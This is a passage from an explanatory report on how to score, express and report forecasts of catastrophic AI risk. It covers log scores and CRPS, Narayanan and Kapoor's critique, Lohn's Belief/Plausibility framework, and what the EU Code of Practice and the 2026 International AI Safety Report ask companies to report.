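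Murray and colleagues cited research showing that people asked for a central value tend to give their mode. No payment for accuracy can make the mode the best answer in general, so expert surveys that pay for accuracy should ask for medians or other quantiles.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. It takes the forecast probability that the damage is below some threshold, calculates the Brier score for that probability, and adds up the results over all thresholds. This is equivalent to

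average distance from a draw to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two draws

so anyone with a file of samples can calculate it without smoothing them first. Lower is better for both scores, and both reward an honest distribution.

The next table compares the company's forecast with a narrower one that has the same median but a standard deviation of 0.75 for the logarithm of the damage. The log scores use the density of that logarithm, and the CRPS is in millions of dollars.

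| Actual damage | Log score, wide | Log score, narrow | CRPS, wide | CRPS, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.3 | 0.6 | 48 | 19 |
| $1 billion | 2.5 | 5.3 | 648 | 815 |
| $10 billion | 6.0 | 19.5 | 9,487 | 9,814 |

If the damage is $10 billion, the narrow forecast gave that outcome almost no probability, and its log score is more than three times the other forecast's. Its CRPS is only 3% higher, because both forecasts put nearly all their probability billions of dollars too low. The log score is therefore better for finding forecasters who treat extreme losses as impossible. It also more heavily penalises a forecaster who is wrong about the tail once and right about everything else.

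### A catastrophe that happens once or never

All these scores average over many forecasts, so a single question about existential catastrophe provides almost no data for them. If the catastrophe happens, there might also be nobody left to do the scoring. Suppose we start by thinking that the sceptics, who put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned, who put it at 25%, are equally likely to be right. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the odds shift towards the sceptics by a factor of 0.999 / 0.75, or 1.33. After waiting more than 70 years, we would give the sceptics a 57% chance of having been right.

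The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this one of their main objections in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take around 100 million forecasts from each with the log score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

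These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from one of them getting easier questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%. By the same kind of calculation, roughly 100,000 questions are enough for either score. If all the questions are about such rare events, roughly 1,000 are enough, which is still a lot but feasible for events such as large hacks or bank failures.

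We can test whether someone overestimates rare events in general, but it is much harder to know whether the result carries over to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on this second point. They point out that if a forecaster who is good at elections announced that aliens would land within a year, the election record wouldn't persuade anyone to believe it.

### Should governments ignore these probabilities?

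Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that there are only three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use the record of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, but in the 2022 persuasion tournament the 75th percentile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters' estimates.

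They also note that a score such as the log score leads an unsure forecaster to report the mean of a range of probabilities, although the forecaster's "true belief" may be closer to the median. But for a single event, the mean is the right number to report because it is the predictive probability.

The usual reply to the wider argument is that ignoring the estimates also means assuming a number. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. A reader makes a similar point in a comment on the essay, saying that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it.

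Their partial answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter sensibly adds that such policies should also help if the risk is high. This works well for cheap measures, but not for expensive ones that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. For those, the government has to decide whether the risk is above the break-even point. Deciding whether a risk is above 0.2% is hard, but easier than choosing between 0.38% and 3%. Publishing the break-even figure also lets critics see exactly what the policy depends on.

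### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes replacing the single probability with something more informative. It starts with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

- *Belief* in a star is the share of faces that we know have one, 1/6.
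- *Plausibility* is the share that could have one, 4/6.
- The probability, going by the faces we have seen, is 1/3.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). A probability of 0.25 can then come from an expert who knows everything except how chance will turn out (0.25, 0.75, 0), or from one who knows almost nothing (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). Plausibility is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

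Suppose a decision-maker can spend $10 billion on a safeguard that is certain to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe. With (0.25, 0.75, 0), the expected loss without the safeguard is $25 billion, so it is worth buying. With (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), the expected loss is $100 million if we use Belief and $99.7 billion if we use Plausibility, so the decision depends on which we choose. Someone who always used Plausibility would pay to prevent practically any disaster that nobody has studied, while someone who always used Belief would ignore all such disasters.

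The numbers are more useful for deciding whether to do research first. Research would tell the well-informed expert nothing new, but the ignorant one has nearly everything left to find out. A distribution over the probability can also show this, and can be used to estimate how much the research is worth, as with the unanimous and divided panels. Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify. The objection is fair for a bell curve drawn around a guess, but Belief and Plausibility avoid the problem by leaving the decision open.

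The formula for probability is also questionable. If we had seen only one face of the die and it had a star, C / (C + N) would give a 100% chance of a star. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as effectively a prior of 0.5, but splitting the ignorance evenly gives different answers from the formula. The die's probability would be 42% instead of 33%, and the ignorant expert's would be 49.9% instead of 25%, so the two experts would no longer agree on 25%.

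Combining experts' views adds a further problem, because the result depends on how each expert's remaining uncertainty is interpreted and on which rule is used. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that this variety is an important shortcoming.

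His practical advice doesn't depend on any of these rules. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability of the catastrophe, and also ask how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it. The answers would show whether two people who both say 25% have the same reasons, and they are useful even if given in words rather than numbers.

### What official documents ask for

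The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits the companies that sign it to estimating the probability and severity of harm from their most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

Under the code, a company can express a risk estimate as a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a matrix that pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. The code doesn't specify whether a single number should be a mean, a median or a mode. Companies must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. They can give this estimate as a time range or a probability distribution, with its assumptions and uncertainties.

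If a company uses a matrix to report a 1–10% chance of €1–10 billion of damage, the expected loss could be anywhere from €10 million to €1 billion. A score of "moderate" is even less informative, and nobody can check it afterwards. But another part of the code calls for companies to add a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments. To measure that accuracy, companies need a record of estimates that can be scored.

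The signatories have since discussed how to produce the forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. To do this, the taskforce would need a rule for pooling the estimates, and the companies would need to report the same statistic.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter option. Developers would model how harm could occur, independent experts would audit these risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They point out that most public estimates cover only what an AI model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate but reveals little about likelihood or harm. They also accept that numbers aren't always feasible,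 and cite the UK's National Risk Register, which plots risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. To check a limit such as "less than a 10% chance of $1 billion of damage", however, a regulator needs the chance of exceeding that amount, so an exceedance curve would suit this system best.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sets no reporting format. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Its headline findings on risk are mostly in words. For example, the press release from the report's Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says companies strengthened safeguards after tests "could not rule out" that their models would help novices develop biological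 weapons. In Lohn's terms, this is a statement about Plausibility, and it does not specify how likely such help is.

The caution is reasonable. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the finding that there is still limited data on how common and how severe AI harms are for the vast majority of risks. But forecasts made only in words can be hard to check. Computer Weekly also quotes the experts as writing that progress up to 2030 could plateau, slow, remain steady or accelerate dramatically, which fits any outcome. If the experts had put a probability on each of the four, readers could score the forecast in 2030.
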